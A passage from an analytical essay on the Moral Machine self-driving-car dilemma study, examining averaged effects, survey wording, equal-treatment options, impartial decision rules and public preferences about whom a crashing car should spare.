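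Weighting was not enough for two of the dimensions, because only pedestrians can cross a road illegally. Comparing all pedestrians with all passengers would have mixed up the effect of being on foot with the effect of breaking the law. The team therefore compared pedestrians with passengers only in scenes without signals, and measured the effect of crossing legally only in scenes with pedestrians on both sides, so the bars in the *Nature* chart summarise different sets of scenes.

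### Criminals, dogs and children

Visitors did not consistently put criminals ahead of pets, although the effect of about 0.6 for humans over pets suggests that they consistently put people first. Agrawal and colleagues found this exception by comparing the answers predicted by a simple model with those predicted by a neural network. The simple model gave each type of character a fixed value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, while the neural network could pick up any pattern in the data. Where their predictions differed most, the simple model was probably missing a pattern.

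The model first needed an extra rule that favoured humans whenever they faced animals. This rule caused new mistakes in scenes with criminals, so the researchers had to add an exception. The percentages below are simple averages over six versions of each scene, which differed in the car's direction and the signal.

| Who faced a dog | Saved in the Moral Machine | Saved in the new experiment |
|---|---|---|
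| Man | 77% | 86% |
| Elderly man | 76% | 85% |
| Homeless person | 74% | 86% |
| Criminal | 47% | 69% |

These figures, unlike the ranking of individual characters, come from scenarios in which visitors chose directly between the dog and the criminal. Visitors saved the dog slightly more often. When the criminal was in the car's path and crossing illegally, they saved him 37% of the time.

For the new experiment, Agrawal and colleagues recruited paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and collected 326 judgements on each version. Participants again saved criminals less often than the other characters, by 9 to 24 percentage points depending on the version. But a clear majority saved the criminal over the dog in all six versions.

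The new sample also showed low regard for criminals, but not the preference for the dog. Careless clicking on the Moral Machine could explain why its figures for the other three characters are closer to 50%, but not why the figure for criminals was below 50%. Visitors to a free online quiz may have been more willing to give a provocative answer, or the two samples may really have differed in their attitudes to crime. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people exclude criminals from the protection they give other humans. The clicks could also reflect a wish to punish, although the researchers think their model already accounted for that by giving criminals a low value.

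The age effect is also an average over cases that differ widely. When the car was heading for a boy and the alternative was an elderly man, Moral Machine visitors saved the boy in 88% of decisions if he was crossing legally and in 64% if he was jaywalking. Adding an adult man to each side made no difference when the boy's side was crossing legally, but when it was jaywalking, visitors saved it in 52% of decisions instead of 64%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that visitors excused a child who was alone but blamed an adult who should have known better.

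They report that a further experiment largely confirmed this, but their table for that experiment shows jaywalking children surviving more often with an adult than without one, the opposite of the Moral Machine result. The column headings may have been swapped, but until someone settles that, the original data are the better evidence for this pattern.

Exceptions like these affect relatively few decisions. The simple model, without the extra rules, correctly predicted 75.6% of choices. Adding all the rules and exceptions raised this to 76.8%, the same as the neural network. Even someone who knew the most common answer to every scene could have predicted only 80.4% of choices, because visitors disagreed with each other.

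### What an average says about majorities

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from what most people prefer, even if everyone answers rationally. A positive effect therefore does not necessarily reflect a majority opinion.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 visitors strongly prefer to save women and do so in every scene. The other 60 slightly prefer to save men, but care more about signals and swerving. They let gender decide only in the one scene in ten where their other concerns balance out. In the other nine, chance determines which side the women are on, so women survive half the time, or in 45% of this group's decisions overall. Across all visitors, women survive in 40% + (60% × 45%) = 67% of decisions and men in 33%. The effect is therefore 0.34 in favour of women,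 although most visitors prefer to save men.

The size of an effect does set a minimum on the share of visitors who favoured a feature. No visitor can have a personal effect above 1, so the average of 0.49 for age means that at least 49% of visitors favoured the young to some degree, if those who answered more often count for more. That falls just short of proving that a majority did. By the same reasoning, the minimum is about 60% for humans over pets and only about 10% for women over men. Abramson and colleagues also derive bounds on the share of people who prefer a feature.

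The individual scenes show a clear majority for sparing children. When the car was heading for a boy and there was no signal, 83% of decisions were to swerve and kill an elderly man instead, although nothing else in the scene favoured the boy. The majorities for sparing women were much smaller in comparable scenes. When the car was heading for a woman, 51% of decisions were to swerve into a man, and when it was heading for an elderly woman, 57% were to swerve into an elderly man.

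Defenders of the AMCE reply that in an election it equals the change in a candidate's expected vote share, whatever form the voters' preferences take, and that it was never meant to measure how many voters favor a characteristic. They see the influence of strong preferences as an advantage. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a characteristic that voters barely care about should have little effect on the result, even if nearly everyone leans the same way.

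This defence is convincing for elections, and the Moral Machine's 74.5% can also be read as the younger group's average vote share. But the public will not vote on each crash. A government would adopt one rule for all crashes and would want to know how many people support it, which an average effect does not show.

Researchers could count supporters directly if they knew each person's effects. *Estimating and Using Individual Marginal Component Effects from Conjoint Experiments* describes a way to calculate these effects, with some changes to the usual design. Zhirkov, Neuner and Scholten examine their predictive validity in *Marginal Component Effects as Measures of Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (2025). A Moral Machine session had only two scenarios on each character dimension, too few to learn much about any one visitor.

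### The mix of scenes

An average effect also depends on p(s), the weight of each setting. Hainmueller and colleagues recommended equal weights for all combinations of features as a default, but said researchers should justify their choice. In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (2021), de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals. They found that 88% used equal weights and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for the weights in the main text.

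De la Cuesta and colleagues show what can go wrong by reanalysing an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people chose between fictional candidates. Being a woman appeared to make almost no difference for candidates for the US Congress (−0.09 percentage points). But the computer had combined characteristics and policies at random, which produced many candidates unlike any real politician. When the reanalysis gave more weight to combinations that resembled actual members of Congress, being a woman was a disadvantage for Republicans and an advantage for Democrats.

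Nobody can make the same correction for the Moral Machine, because there is no record of how often real cars face each kind of dilemma. When there is no natural population to match, de la Cuesta and colleagues advise researchers to try several plausible mixes and see how much the result changes. Awad and colleagues partly did this by estimating the character effects separately for different signals, for passengers and pedestrians, and for staying and swerving.

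The weights matter because age had more influence in some scenes than in others. In the scenarios Agrawal and colleagues tabulated between children and elderly people, the margin in favour of the child's side ranged from 0.04, for a boy jaywalking with an adult in the car's path, to 0.88, for a girl crossing legally while the car headed for an elderly woman. The same visitors would therefore produce a much smaller age effect in a survey where most children jaywalked with their families than in one where children always crossed legally.

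## What changed when people could choose equal treatment

In April 2019, Bigman and Gray, two psychologists at the University of North Carolina, asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom whether self-driving cars should save men or women. Among participants who had to choose, 87.7% saved the women. Other participants could also answer that the car should treat men and women equally, and 97.9% of them did. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for age, fitness and social status. Bigman and Gray concluded that people want self-driving cars to ignore such features.

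The Moral Machine's team replied in the same issue of *Nature* with unpublished data from their site, where more than half a million visitors could indicate that a feature should not count. Those data support Bigman and Gray on some features but not on age.

### Two answers or three

Each new question asked how self-driving cars should be programmed on a single dimension, for example to kill children and save elderly people or the reverse. The questions had no pictures or mixed groups of characters. Eight questions covered all of the Moral Machine's dimensions except species. Participants were randomly assigned to see only two answers (1,129 people) or to see the equal-treatment option as well (1,223 people).

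Bigman and Gray recruited both national samples through Prolific, an online panel. They aimed to match each country's mix of age, gender and ethnicity, but the American sample had somewhat too few older people. They had announced in advance that they would exclude anyone who failed an attention check, and 647 people, more than a fifth of the sample, failed one. One check required participants to recall whether they had been offered an option of equal treatment, which was what differed between the groups.

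The many exclusions cannot have produced the main result. Even if all 647 excluded people had been in the three-option group and none had chosen to treat men and women equally, 64% of that enlarged group would still have chosen equal treatment. On the same assumption, just over half would have chosen equal treatment regardless of age.

Without the two-option group, a majority for equal treatment would have been hard to interpret, because the survey differed from the Moral Machine in many ways. Participants were paid, lived in one of two rich Western countries, and chose a general policy instead of looking at a particular crash. All of this was also true of the two-option group, who still gave discriminatory answers. Their options allowed no other kind of answer, but they didn't have to agree on whom to save, and nearly nine in ten saved women.

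Random assignment had made the groups comparable, so the difference between them must come from the third option. At most 2.1% of the three-option group chose to save women. So about 86% of participants would have saved women if forced to choose, but did not want the car to make that choice.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, quote further results from the supplement to the comment. When people had to choose between saving children and saving elderly people, 96.1% saved the children. When they could also choose equal treatment, 77.3% did so, 22.2% saved the children and 0.5% saved the elderly. Adding that option also reduced the share who saved the larger group, from 99.6% to 60.0%.

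Most participants, then, did have a gender preference, but they used it only when they had to choose. Someone can believe that neither sex should come first, and also that women should be rescued before men if one sex has to, but the Moral Machine recorded only the second belief.

### How close the match was

Bigman and Gray write that their two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's, and they take this as validation of their simpler questions. The preferences differ in size but run in the same direction, which also suggests that the direction was not specific to the people who found the Moral Machine website.

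Paulo and colleagues give the Moral Machine's average effects as 0.12 for gender, 0.49 for age and 0.51 for group size. These correspond to majorities of 56% for women, 74.5% for the young and 75.5% for the larger group. In the two-option group, the majorities were 87.7%, 96.1% and 99.6%. The difference between the shares favoring women and men in that group was 0.75, more than six times the published effect.

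Much of the gap in the age results disappears when both studies compare children with elderly people. Bigman and Gray asked only about these two groups, but the Moral Machine's average also includes scenes with ordinary adults. In the Moral Machine scenes that Agrawal and colleagues counted between a boy and an elderly man without a signal, visitors saved the boy in 88% of decisions on average. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* reports similar results from a driving experiment in which participants had to hit someone in one of two lanes. They saved a child about 90% of the time, whether the alternative was an adult or an elderly person, but only 72% saved an adult over an elderly person.

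Gender is harder to reconcile. When one man faced one woman and there was no signal, Moral Machine visitors saved the woman in 66% of decisions. Many of those who saved the man may have cared more about whether the car swerved. The figures fit a population in which 51% always save the woman, 19% always save the man and 30% keep the car on course whoever is in front of it. Without that last group, the split is 73 to 27 in favour of women, still well short of 87.7%.

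In the policy question, participants had only gender to go on, so even a very slight preference for women would have decided their answer, because a forced choice doesn't record how strong a preference is. Differences between the samples, or careless clicking on the website, might explain the rest.

None of this weakens the comparison between the two randomised groups, which does not depend on the Moral Machine. But it means the questions were not interchangeable with the Moral Machine's scenes. The cleanest test would have been to add the third answer to those scenes, where people who wanted to ignore gender could already decide by the signals or the car's direction.

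### A third answer that mentions killing

In Bigman and Gray's first experiment, Study 1, "treat equally" was the only answer that did not mention killing. Some participants might have chosen it because it sounded pleasant, or because they imagined that nobody would die. To address this problem, Bigman and Gray ran Study 2 in July 2019, after submitting their comment to *Nature*. They asked 843 Americans on Mechanical Turk the same questions, but in the new third answer the car decided whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person was a man or a woman.

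The table lists the results for all eight questions. Where it has no percentage, it gives only the most common answer.

| Question | "Treat equally" (Study 1) | "Without considering" (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.9% equal treatment | 92.6% equal treatment |
| Fitness | Equal treatment | 88.8% equal treatment |
| Social status | Equal treatment | 84.7% equal treatment |
| Age | 77.3% equal treatment, 22.2% save the young | 61.1% equal treatment, 38.8% save the young |
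| Passengers or pedestrians | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Swerve or stay on course | Equal treatment | Equal treatment |
| Law | Equal treatment | 53.1% save the law-abiding |
| Group size | 60.0% save more, 39.7% equal treatment | 81.6% save more, 17.9% equal treatment |

The supplement swaps the Study 2 figures for larger and smaller groups, as Bigman confirmed to Paulo and colleagues. The table has them in the right order.

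In both studies, fewer people chose equal treatment than chose to save the larger group. Its 39.7% share in Study 1 is still oddly high, given that only 0.4% of participants with two options chose to save the smaller group. Some participants may have understood equal treatment to mean that every life counts the same, which is a reason to save more lives rather than to ignore the numbers. When the wording made clear that the car would disregard the numbers, fewer than half as many people chose that option.

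The majority answer to the law question reversed under the blunter wording, with a narrow majority now wanting the car to spare people who obeyed the law. Nearly all participants in Study 2 wanted the car to ignore whether someone was a man or a woman, but most let it consider how many people were at risk and whether they had broken the law. Participants were therefore not simply choosing the option that sounded fairest each time.

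In Study 3, Bigman and Gray described two cars to 993 Americans and asked which should be allowed on the road. One car made decisions using only structural features, such as saving more people and not swerving. The other also considered personal features, including age, gender and status. 89.9% of participants chose the first car.

This question has an advantage over the others because both cars came with some instructions about what to do in a crash. But it was a forced choice, so someone who wanted cars to protect children but was appalled by ranking people by status had to accept both or neither. In Study 2, which drew on the same online marketplace, 38.8% had wanted to save the young, yet only 10.1% chose the car that took personal features into account. Many of those who chose the other car were probably objecting to the use of gender and status, not age.

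### The thought experiment about race

Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had forced visitors to choose between sparing Black people and sparing white people. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not mean people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race. Bigman and Gray think the same reasoning applies to the features the survey did include, and that few people would want to live among cars that discriminate by sex, age or class either.

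The example shows that a consistent pattern in forced choices can differ from what people would endorse as a rule. It is a weaker argument about any particular feature, because it relies on the reader already finding that feature as irrelevant as race. Most people seem to see gender that way. Age is more controversial, even among people who believe in equality. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* distinguishes egalitarian treatment, which rules out any use of age, from egalitarian consideration, which can allow it because a younger person has more life left to enjoy. A rule that favoured children would also favour everyone at some point in their lives, whereas a rule that favoured one race would always favour the same people.

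Participants rejected equal treatment more often for age than for gender. In Study 2, about 7% rejected it for men and women, but 39% rejected it for children and elderly people.

### Could visitors have ignored a feature?

In their reply, Awad and colleagues accept that the Moral Machine gave visitors no way to state a preference for equal treatment, but argue that visitors could still act on one. Every scene varied at least two dimensions, so someone who thought age should not matter could ignore it and choose based on another dimension. If millions of people had done this, the age effect would have vanished and age would have ranked last among the nine dimensions.

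If the Moral Machine's visitors had held the same views as the participants in Study 2 and acted on them, the average effect for gender would have been at most about 0.07, because only 7.4% of participants rejected the third answer, equal treatment, and nobody's personal effect can exceed 1. The average would have reached that limit only if everyone in that 7.4% favoured women and let gender decide every time.

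| Personal feature | Largest effect if visitors had acted on the Study 2 answers | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Fitness | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Social status | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Age | 0.39 | 0.49 |

All four published effects exceed the maximum. For gender and fitness, the excess is small enough that differences between the American survey-takers and the website's international visitors could explain it. For status, the published effect is more than twice the maximum. Unless the two populations strongly disagreed about status, some visitors must have saved executives over homeless people while believing that a car should not do so.

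This is not surprising, because ignoring age takes some effort when the two pictures differ mainly in age, and nothing on the site suggested doing so. The reply is right that impartial visitors had some way to express their view, but it assumes that people who wanted to could easily have kept features such as age from affecting their answers.

### What the rewording changed

Awad and colleagues' other main objection is to the wording. They point out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two answers of Study 1 but not in the third, which made the third more attractive. They suggest an opposite version, in which the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and call it equally valid. But this version is hardly neutral, because "indiscriminately" suggests recklessness and a hurried reader might think that the car kills both groups.

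The wording of Study 2 falls between these extremes, and the reply uses it as evidence. On half of the eight questions, the share choosing equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in Study 1. (The version printed in *Nature* has a fall of 16 points "to 27%", which is a mistake: the figure for age, for instance, fell by 16 points to 61.1%.)

Support for equal treatment was still 84.7% for status in Study 2, so it cannot have fallen by more than 15.3 points. The fall for fitness cannot have exceeded 11.2 points, and the fall for gender was 5.3. The four large drops must therefore be among the questions on age, group size, law, swerving, and the choice between passengers and pedestrians. Age and group size account for two of them. The objection seriously weakens the 77.3% result for age but has very little effect on the results for gender, fitness and status.

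Even for age, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Study 1 used American and British samples from one panel, and Study 2, three months later, used a convenience sample of Americans from another. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two wordings. The meaning also changed, since "treat equally" could cover several policies, while the new answer meant specifically that the car should disregard a feature.

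### Answers that sound good

Changing the wording does not remove social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. Awad and colleagues warn that an explicit equality option is vulnerable to this bias, though they say other methods are not immune. A participant with a mild prejudice in favour of rich people can hide it by choosing the third answer, and "without considering" someone's status sounds nearly as respectable as "treat equally". Bigman and Gray themselves note that people whose actions perpetuate inequality often speak in favour of equality.

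The results for group size suggest how much an attractive phrase can affect the answers. The share choosing equal treatment on that question fell by about 22 points when the wording was more explicit. If the phrase inflated the Study 1 results for gender and age by the same amount, 76% would still have chosen equal treatment for gender and 55% for age. This is only a rough guide, because people may feel more pressure to appear fair when a question is about gender than when it is about how many people are in each group.

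How much the problem matters also depends on what the answers are for. They may well overstate how egalitarian people's private feelings are. But the Moral Machine's team wanted to predict how the public would react to the rules in self-driving cars, and public reactions are subject to the same pressures. If a manufacturer announced a car programmed to save executives first, people would judge it knowing that others were listening, and their objections would hurt sales just as much if some were insincere.

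### The sliders

The most valuable data in the reply comes from the team's own site. After the 13 scenarios, visitors who agreed to help the researchers understand their decisions saw nine sliders, one for each dimension. The slider for age had a baby at the left end and an elderly person at the right, and visitors could move it towards whichever they wanted to save. The middle meant that neither should have priority. It had no label, so people could not have been drawn to it by its wording.

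The site started each slider at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, rather than in the middle, and based that estimate on the choices the person had just made. Awad and colleagues analysed the answers of 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

They report which position was most common:

- **Equality was the most common answer** for gender, fitness, social status, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving against staying on course.
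- **Equality was not the most common answer** for species, group size, age and law. Here the answers leaned clearly towards humans, larger groups, the young, and pedestrians crossing legally.

The team reads this as confirming the survey. The four dimensions in the second list had strong effects in the Moral Machine, and four of the five in the first had weak ones. They acknowledge that status is the exception, because visitors had favoured high-status people in the scenes but treated both groups equally on the slider. They suggest that the choices in the scenes reflected an implicit bias, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

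This concession goes beyond one dimension because it includes Bigman and Gray's general claim that a large, precisely measured effect in the Moral Machine can be something respondents would not want in a car. It also fits the calculation above, in which status had by far the largest gap between what visitors chose and what Study 2's participants said they wanted.

However, the sliders' starting positions are a serious weakness. A session had only two scenarios designed to test age, so a visitor who had saved the younger group both times may well have found the slider already set far towards the baby. People tend to stay close to a number or position they have been given, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. Paulo and colleagues suggest that visitors may also have stayed close because they did not want to contradict decisions they had made a few minutes earlier. They add, fairly, that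 the Moral Machine team had not designed the sliders as a test of equal treatment.

Visitors also commonly left sliders alone. They had to move only one of the nine to be counted. Only 190,862 people, about a third of the total, moved the least-used slider, and the rest left it at the site's estimate.

The team repeated the analysis for each slider using only the people who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This is strong evidence that people favored equal treatment on the dimensions where equality came first. A visitor who had saved women once and men once might have started near the middle on gender and left the slider there, but the second analysis excludes such people. Everyone it counts at the midpoint had moved the slider there from a position based on their own choices.

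The repeated analysis is less convincing for age. Someone who dragged the slider from the baby's end halfway to the midpoint had moved a long way towards equality, but still counted as favouring the young. The reply also reports the most common position instead of the share of visitors near the middle, so its results are hard to compare with the percentages in Study 2.

The sliders probably understate the wish for equal treatment, because they started from the visitors' forced choices, while the three-option questions probably overstate it. Equal treatment came first with both methods for gender, fitness and social status, so neither bias is likely to have produced that result on its own. Embarrassment could have influenced both sets of answers, but only if it was common among anonymous website visitors as well as paid participants.

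The same agreement holds for the choice between passengers and pedestrians and for the choice of whether to swerve, although it is less clear what a car would do if it treated swerving and staying on course equally. By contrast, people preferred to save larger groups in every version of the question. Favoring people who obey the law was the top response on the sliders and in Study 2, but in Study 1 more people chose "treat equally".

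### Why age remains in dispute

Age is the only personal feature on which the two sides' data conflict. Slider responses leaned towards the young, while majorities in both three-option studies chose equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that such differences may arise because the methods are imperfect measures of the same stable preferences, or because people's preferences are still fragmented and inconsistent and each method brings out a different part of them.

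A later experiment favours the second explanation for age. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 102 people about a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. In the third answer, the car followed a definite rule that ignored who the victims were, such as choosing at random. This answer never used the word "equally", and the answers stated who would be killed. Each participant saw three versions of every dilemma, each with a different rule.

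Participants chose the impartial rule in 89.5% of their answers on gender and 73.5% on status. On age, they chose it in only 41.2% and saved the child in the other 58.8%. The sample was small, but the age result is more credible because one of the three researchers, Bigman, had argued in 2020 that people want cars to ignore age.

Across these experiments, the share of people who wanted to save the young rose as the alternative became more concrete. It was 22.2% when the third answer was "treat equally", 38.8% when it was for the car to decide whom to kill without considering age, 58.8% when it was for the car to follow a definite rule, and 96.1% when there was no third answer. The samples differed, so the wording may not account for every increase. But the answers on gender changed little across the same three wordings, with 97.9%, 92.6% and 89.5% of people choosing the impartial answer.

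Many people evidently do want cars to protect children, and the forced choice did not create that preference. But it obscured how readily a large part of the public would give up that preference for equal treatment, at least until someone explained what the car would do instead.

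## What equal treatment tells a car to do

Participants who asked for equal treatment rejected a trait such as gender or age as a reason for choosing a victim, but that did not settle what the car should do. Bigman and Gray suggest that a car could in effect value all lives equally by ignoring gender, age and class, or by failing to detect them. A car with failed brakes would still have to stay on course or swerve, and it would hit someone either way.

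Paulo and colleagues, who ran the 2025 experiment with 102 people, think that what these participants want should be called "impartiality", not "equality". In the sense they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert, a choice is impartial if a certain sort of consideration, here the victims' personal features, has no influence on it. Impartiality in this sense only excludes reasons, so a working program also needs a decision rule that settles what the car does.

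### Two crashes under four rules

In one of their examples, a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. In another, the choice is between one death and three. In the table, the three people are assumed to be in the car's path.

| Decision rule | A woman ahead, a man to the side | Three people ahead, one to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Each has a 50% chance of dying | The three have the same 50% chance of dying as the one |
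| Inaction | The woman dies | The three die |
| Alternation | Depends on the previous crash | Depends on the previous crash |
| Saving the larger group | No answer | The one dies |

All four rules ignore personal features, but their results differ. In the second crash, saving the larger group kills one person, while choosing at random kills two on average. Inaction also kills two on average if cars are equally likely to be heading for either group. In the first crash, the groups are the same size, so a car programmed to save the larger group would need another rule for ties.

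Inaction shows most clearly why Paulo and colleagues separate impartiality from equality. The woman dies because she happened to be in the way, and the man was never at risk. She did not have an equal chance of surviving, but her gender played no part in the decision, since a man in her place would have died too. Many people would want equal treatment to apply to the two people in this crash, even if men and women would have equal chances over many crashes.

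Some crashes call for a combination of rules. Paulo and colleagues describe a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A rule of inaction would kill both, and a random choice among the three outcomes would do so a third of the time. A rule to save as many people as possible would make the car swerve but would not determine the direction. The sensible impartial program discards the outcome with two deaths and then chooses at random between the other two.

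They also consider a looser kind of impartiality, which requires ignoring only morally irrelevant differences. On that view, a car could save a doctor over a criminal and still be impartial, if the doctor's usefulness is morally relevant. They set this version aside because it reopens the argument about which differences are relevant, but some participants may well think this way, particularly about children.

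### Which rule people preferred

Each participant answered nine questions, one for every combination of dilemma (gender, status or age) and rule (inaction, random choice or alternation). Every dilemma had one person on each side, so saving the larger group was not among the rules.

| | Share choosing the impartial answer |
|---|---|
| All nine questions | 68% |
| Inaction | 76% |
| Random choice | 67% |
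| Alternation | 61% |
| Gender dilemma | 90% |
| Status dilemma | 74% |
| Age dilemma | 41% |

Each participant gave nine answers, which are not independent of one another. But even if each participant had given the same answer to all nine questions, leaving in effect only 102 answers, the margin of error around 68% would be about 9 percentage points. That would still be a clear majority. The comparison between rules is also fairly reliable, because every participant judged all three.

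The 68% depends on which dilemmas the researchers picked. It is an average over three, and another question about age would probably have lowered it. The significance test they report for an overall preference applies to only one of the nine questions, the gender dilemma with inaction, which was the baseline of their regression.

Paulo and colleagues find the popularity of inaction understandable, since it involves no deliberate decision to kill anyone. Alternation may have come last partly because of how they worded it. In the status dilemma, the car would alternate between running over the doctor and running over the homeless person. It would have to recognise which was which and keep a tally, so the victims' status would help to decide who died. This is closer to a quota than to impartiality in Gert's sense. A car that alternated between swerving and staying on course would not need to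 know the victims' status.

### Why the age figure was so low

In Bigman and Gray's two studies, 77% and 61% of participants chose equal treatment for age. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from Paulo and colleagues' 41%, which has a margin of error of at most 10 points. The recruitment panel is not an obvious explanation either, because Paulo and colleagues used Prolific, as Bigman and Gray did in the study that produced the 77%.

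Paulo and colleagues point to the wording, since their participants could choose impartiality only by accepting a specific rule. Someone who liked the idea of ignoring age but disliked leaving a child's life to chance might have accepted Bigman and Gray's vaguer answer but rejected the specific rule.

The regression gives this some support. On the age dilemma, its coefficients imply that a typical participant had about a 56% chance of choosing the impartial answer when the rule was inaction, 32% when it was random choice and 20% when it was alternation. These are rough estimates, because the model assumes that changing the rule matters equally in all three dilemmas. But they suggest that a study offering inaction as the only impartial answer might have found a nearly even split on age.

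The rules themselves cannot have been very off-putting, because participants accepted them in nine in ten answers on gender. Someone who barely cares whether the man or the woman survives gives up little by accepting a coin toss, but someone who wants to save the child gives up a good deal, and any drawback in the rule may then be enough to make them reject it.

### Why the Moral Machine found so little inaction

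If inaction is a popular way of being impartial, the Moral Machine's results are puzzling. Every scenario had one outcome in which the car stayed on course, so a visitor who wanted the car always to do so could have chosen that outcome in all 13 scenarios. Yet the average effect for staying on course was only 0.06, the weakest of the nine effects measured.

Part of the explanation is that an impartial visitor did not always need to rely on inaction. A visitor might save humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers, and stay on course only when none of these differed. If that happened in one scene in three, this visitor's own effect for staying on course would be about 0.33. Up to 18% of visitors could then have followed the rule without pushing the average above 0.06, provided that everyone else was neutral about swerving. The effect was much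 larger, at 0.30, in scenes with one man, one woman and no signal, where visitors had little else to base a choice on. That is still far below what the 90% figure for the gender dilemma would suggest.

The other part concerns what a single click can express. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish judging one case from judging a decision rule, which assigns an outcome to every possible case. They argue that equal treatment is a property of the whole rule. If a car kills a woman instead of a man, whether it treats men and women equally depends on what it would have done if the man and woman had changed places.

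Take two scenes, one with a woman in the car's path and a man to the side, and one with their positions reversed. Leaving chance aside, there are four possible rules:

| Rule | Woman in the path | Man in the path | Ignores gender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay on course | Woman dies | Man dies | Yes |
| Always swerve | Man dies | Woman dies | Yes |
| Always save the woman | Man dies | Woman survives, man dies | No |
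| Always save the man | Woman dies | Woman dies | No |

A visitor who lets the woman die in the first scene may be following the first rule or the last. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from case-by-case answers, and that a program that learns from such answers can adopt a rule the person would strongly dislike. Their results come from a mathematical model, so they show that these problems can occur, but not how often.

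This only partly solves the puzzle, because a visitor who had already settled on inaction could apply it one scene at a time, and those choices would have shown up in the average. The weak preference for inaction is therefore good evidence that few visitors arrived with a firm rule of never swerving, or invented one there. The site could not record a wish for impartiality from someone who had no decision rule in mind. When Awad and colleagues argued that impartial visitors could have ignored age and decided based on another dimension, they assumed that such visitors had already found another rule to use.

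The experiment by Paulo and colleagues gave participants the rule, which they could simply accept. Inaction was only 9 percentage points more popular than random choice and 15 more popular than alternation, so most of its 76% support seems to come from what the three rules had in common. Staying on course appears to attract people mainly as a way to avoid ranking the victims. It would not have looked like a way to avoid ranking them on the Moral Machine, because the visitor had to click on a picture of a particular person's death.

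### Outrage at deliberate choices

Awad and colleagues predicted a backlash against cars that sacrifice children. De Freitas and Cikara (2021) studied anger more directly in *Deliberately prejudiced self-driving vehicles elicit the most outrage*. According to Paulo and colleagues, the study found that people were morally outraged by cars programmed to deliberately kill members of a particular group, such as the elderly or the young, even when they did not favour that group. They were less outraged by cars that killed at random.

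This weakens the argument that forced choices predict public reactions. A regulator who told cars to spare children at the expense of elderly people would be telling them to kill elderly people deliberately. Many people who would save the child in a forced choice might still be outraged by that instruction. People would no doubt also be upset if a car killed a child, but their anger would not show that they wanted a rule favouring children. The answers people give when they can ask for equal treatment seem to be the better guide to public reactions, although outrage at an imaginary car is also only a survey response.

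De Freitas and Cikara take their results as a reason to prefer random choice. Paulo and colleagues suggest instead that people accept random killing because it is impartial, and see nothing attractive in randomness itself. Inaction was more popular in their own study, which fits this reading.

### A coin toss between one loss and two

If people valued random choice only because it ignores personal features, they should abandon it when another impartial rule would do less harm. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) report experiments with 935 people that come close to testing this.

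In the first, students at a German university spent ten minutes moving sliders on a screen and earned €8.70 on average, about an hour's wage for a student assistant. Each decider then had to cancel the earnings of either one person or two others, or let a computer choose between these options with equal probability. The deciders saw only a code such as "F4" for each person and did not know how much anyone had earned. The situation was hypothetical for 52 deciders and involved real money for another 50.

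A later experiment gave 389 Americans a similar choice. An empty self-driving car had to kill one pedestrian on one sidewalk or two on the other, or choose between the sidewalks at random. Neither sidewalk was the default, so doing nothing was not an option.

| Situation | Harm one person | Harm two people | Choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings, hypothetical | 55.8% | 9.6% | 34.6% |
| Earnings, real | 48% | 6% | 46% |
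| Car crash | 67.6% | 1.8% | 30.6% |

Saving the larger group would also have ignored everyone's age, gender and status, but nearly a third of the Americans chose the random draw, which would kill 1.5 people on average instead of one. They seem to have wanted each person to have an equal chance, or to have objected to weighing lives by number. Paulo and colleagues could say that these participants were being impartial about numbers as well as personal features. But then people disagree about what impartiality rules out, and a majority in favour of it has not agreed on how to program the car.

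The data are too thin to support Bodenschatz and colleagues' conclusion that people are more inclined to randomise when the consequences are real. With about 50 people in each group, a gap of at least 11 points would arise by chance roughly one time in four even if real money made no difference. The experiment does show that the wish to randomise persists when other people's money is at stake, which is useful because most research on these dilemmas uses only hypothetical choices.

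The researchers also considered less flattering motives. Deciders could not have been avoiding knowledge of the result, because they knew they would learn who had lost money even if the computer chose. To find out whether deciders were just avoiding a decision, the researchers asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among three deciders according to how moral their choices were. The one who had randomised received 45.1 points on average, the one who had taken money from one person 43.6, and the one who had taken it from two people the remaining 11. The ratings make a moral motive plausible, but an act can be both morally respectable and a convenient way to avoid deciding, and the raters had not made the decision themselves.

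In the last experiment, 372 Americans chose how an algorithm should assign its one specialist to one of two COVID-19 patients. One was 50 years old with a 75% probability of survival, and the other was 59 with an 85% probability. A random draw was the choice of 51.1%, while 32% chose to save the older patient with the better odds and 16.9% the younger one. Randomising was much more popular than in the car case, perhaps because no option was clearly less harmful. The pandemic may also have made the case feel more real, and the patients, unlike the pedestrians, had personal features. It is unclear from this comparison which of these differences explains the result.

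The low support for the younger patient is a reminder that a preference for the young depends on how young they are. A nine-year gap between two middle-aged patients is a much weaker reason to favor the younger one than a gap of decades between a child and an elderly person.

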